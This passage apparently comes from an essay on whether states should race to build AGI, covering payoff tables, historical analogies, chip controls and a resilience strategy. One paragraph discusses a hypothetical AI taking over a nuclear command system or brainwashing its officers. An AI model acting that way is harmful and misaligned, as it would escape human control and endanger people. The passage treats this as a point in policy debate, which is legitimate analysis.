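| | Both hold back | Only you race | Both race | Only your rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

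In the last row, racing does no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it still does better if the rival races, and a cautious government can't rule that out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion that racing is no longer the best choice in every case is therefore true only in a narrow sense. They rely on international agreements and carefully designed threats to make the rival less likely to race. The numbers in both models are invented, but they show why it matters whether governments believe a small lead is decisive. The more governments expect to gain from racing while the rival holds back, the harder it is to persuade them to stop.

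History contains examples of both attack and restraint. Mueller mentions that Japan's leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought their position would otherwise become hopeless. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its atomic monopoly, although some generals wanted to. Mueller suggests that China's leaders could also wait for the United States to reach AGI first, steal what they could, and try to use the technology better, much as the American and Japanese navies did with Britain's aircraft carrier.

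Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its military power. The American government would find this hard, because AI companies get more attention and raise more money by promising enormous changes. Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because no state knows what its rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, and thinks speed makes companies neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on governments being open, which is unlikely if they think the winner will dominate the loser.

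*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever gets it first. The country would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to quickly counter new AI weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. Its main attraction is that it would help whether or not a small lead proved decisive. But spare data centres and strict security cost money and can slow research, and the government would have to persuade private companies to accept them.

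### Where history stops being evidence

The earlier cases are good evidence about AI as long as people use it as a tool, because soldiers still have to learn what it can do, factories still have to build the weapons it controls, and enemies can still jam or deceive it. They are weaker evidence as AI takes over inventing, manufacturing and organising. For example, Prussia's slowness in fielding the needle gun is weak evidence of how fast automated factories could build drones.

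Arguments about superintelligence can also be impossible to test against evidence. Fearon compares them to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they play. If someone suggests that AI could take over a country's nuclear command system, the obvious answer is to disconnect the system. That person can then suggest that AI could brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon has no answer to that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems of a country facing such an AI.

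Fearon proposes some limits that would apply even to superintelligence. It could not break the laws of physics. It also could not predict the route of an attack if a general chose it by tossing a coin in private, at least until the general gave the order. These limits are useful because they don't depend on history, but they leave a lot open, including whether a superintelligence could find a submarine.

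Groves expected his control of uranium to delay a Soviet bomb for much longer than it did, and American officials now hope that controlling advanced chips will hold China back. His mistake is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about chips, but we can't use it to predict whether the delay will be longer or shorter this time, because the two cases differ. Soviet prospectors only had to find uranium in the ground, whereas China has to learn how to make chips that only a few factories in the world can produce. On the other hand, China can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, which the Soviet Union could not do with American uranium.

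No state has tried to disarm a large nuclear power by force, so there is no direct historical test of the hardest step in the argument for permanent dominance. The lack of any attempt in eighty years suggests that governments have found the risk too great. But none of those governments had superintelligence or expected a rival to have it within months.
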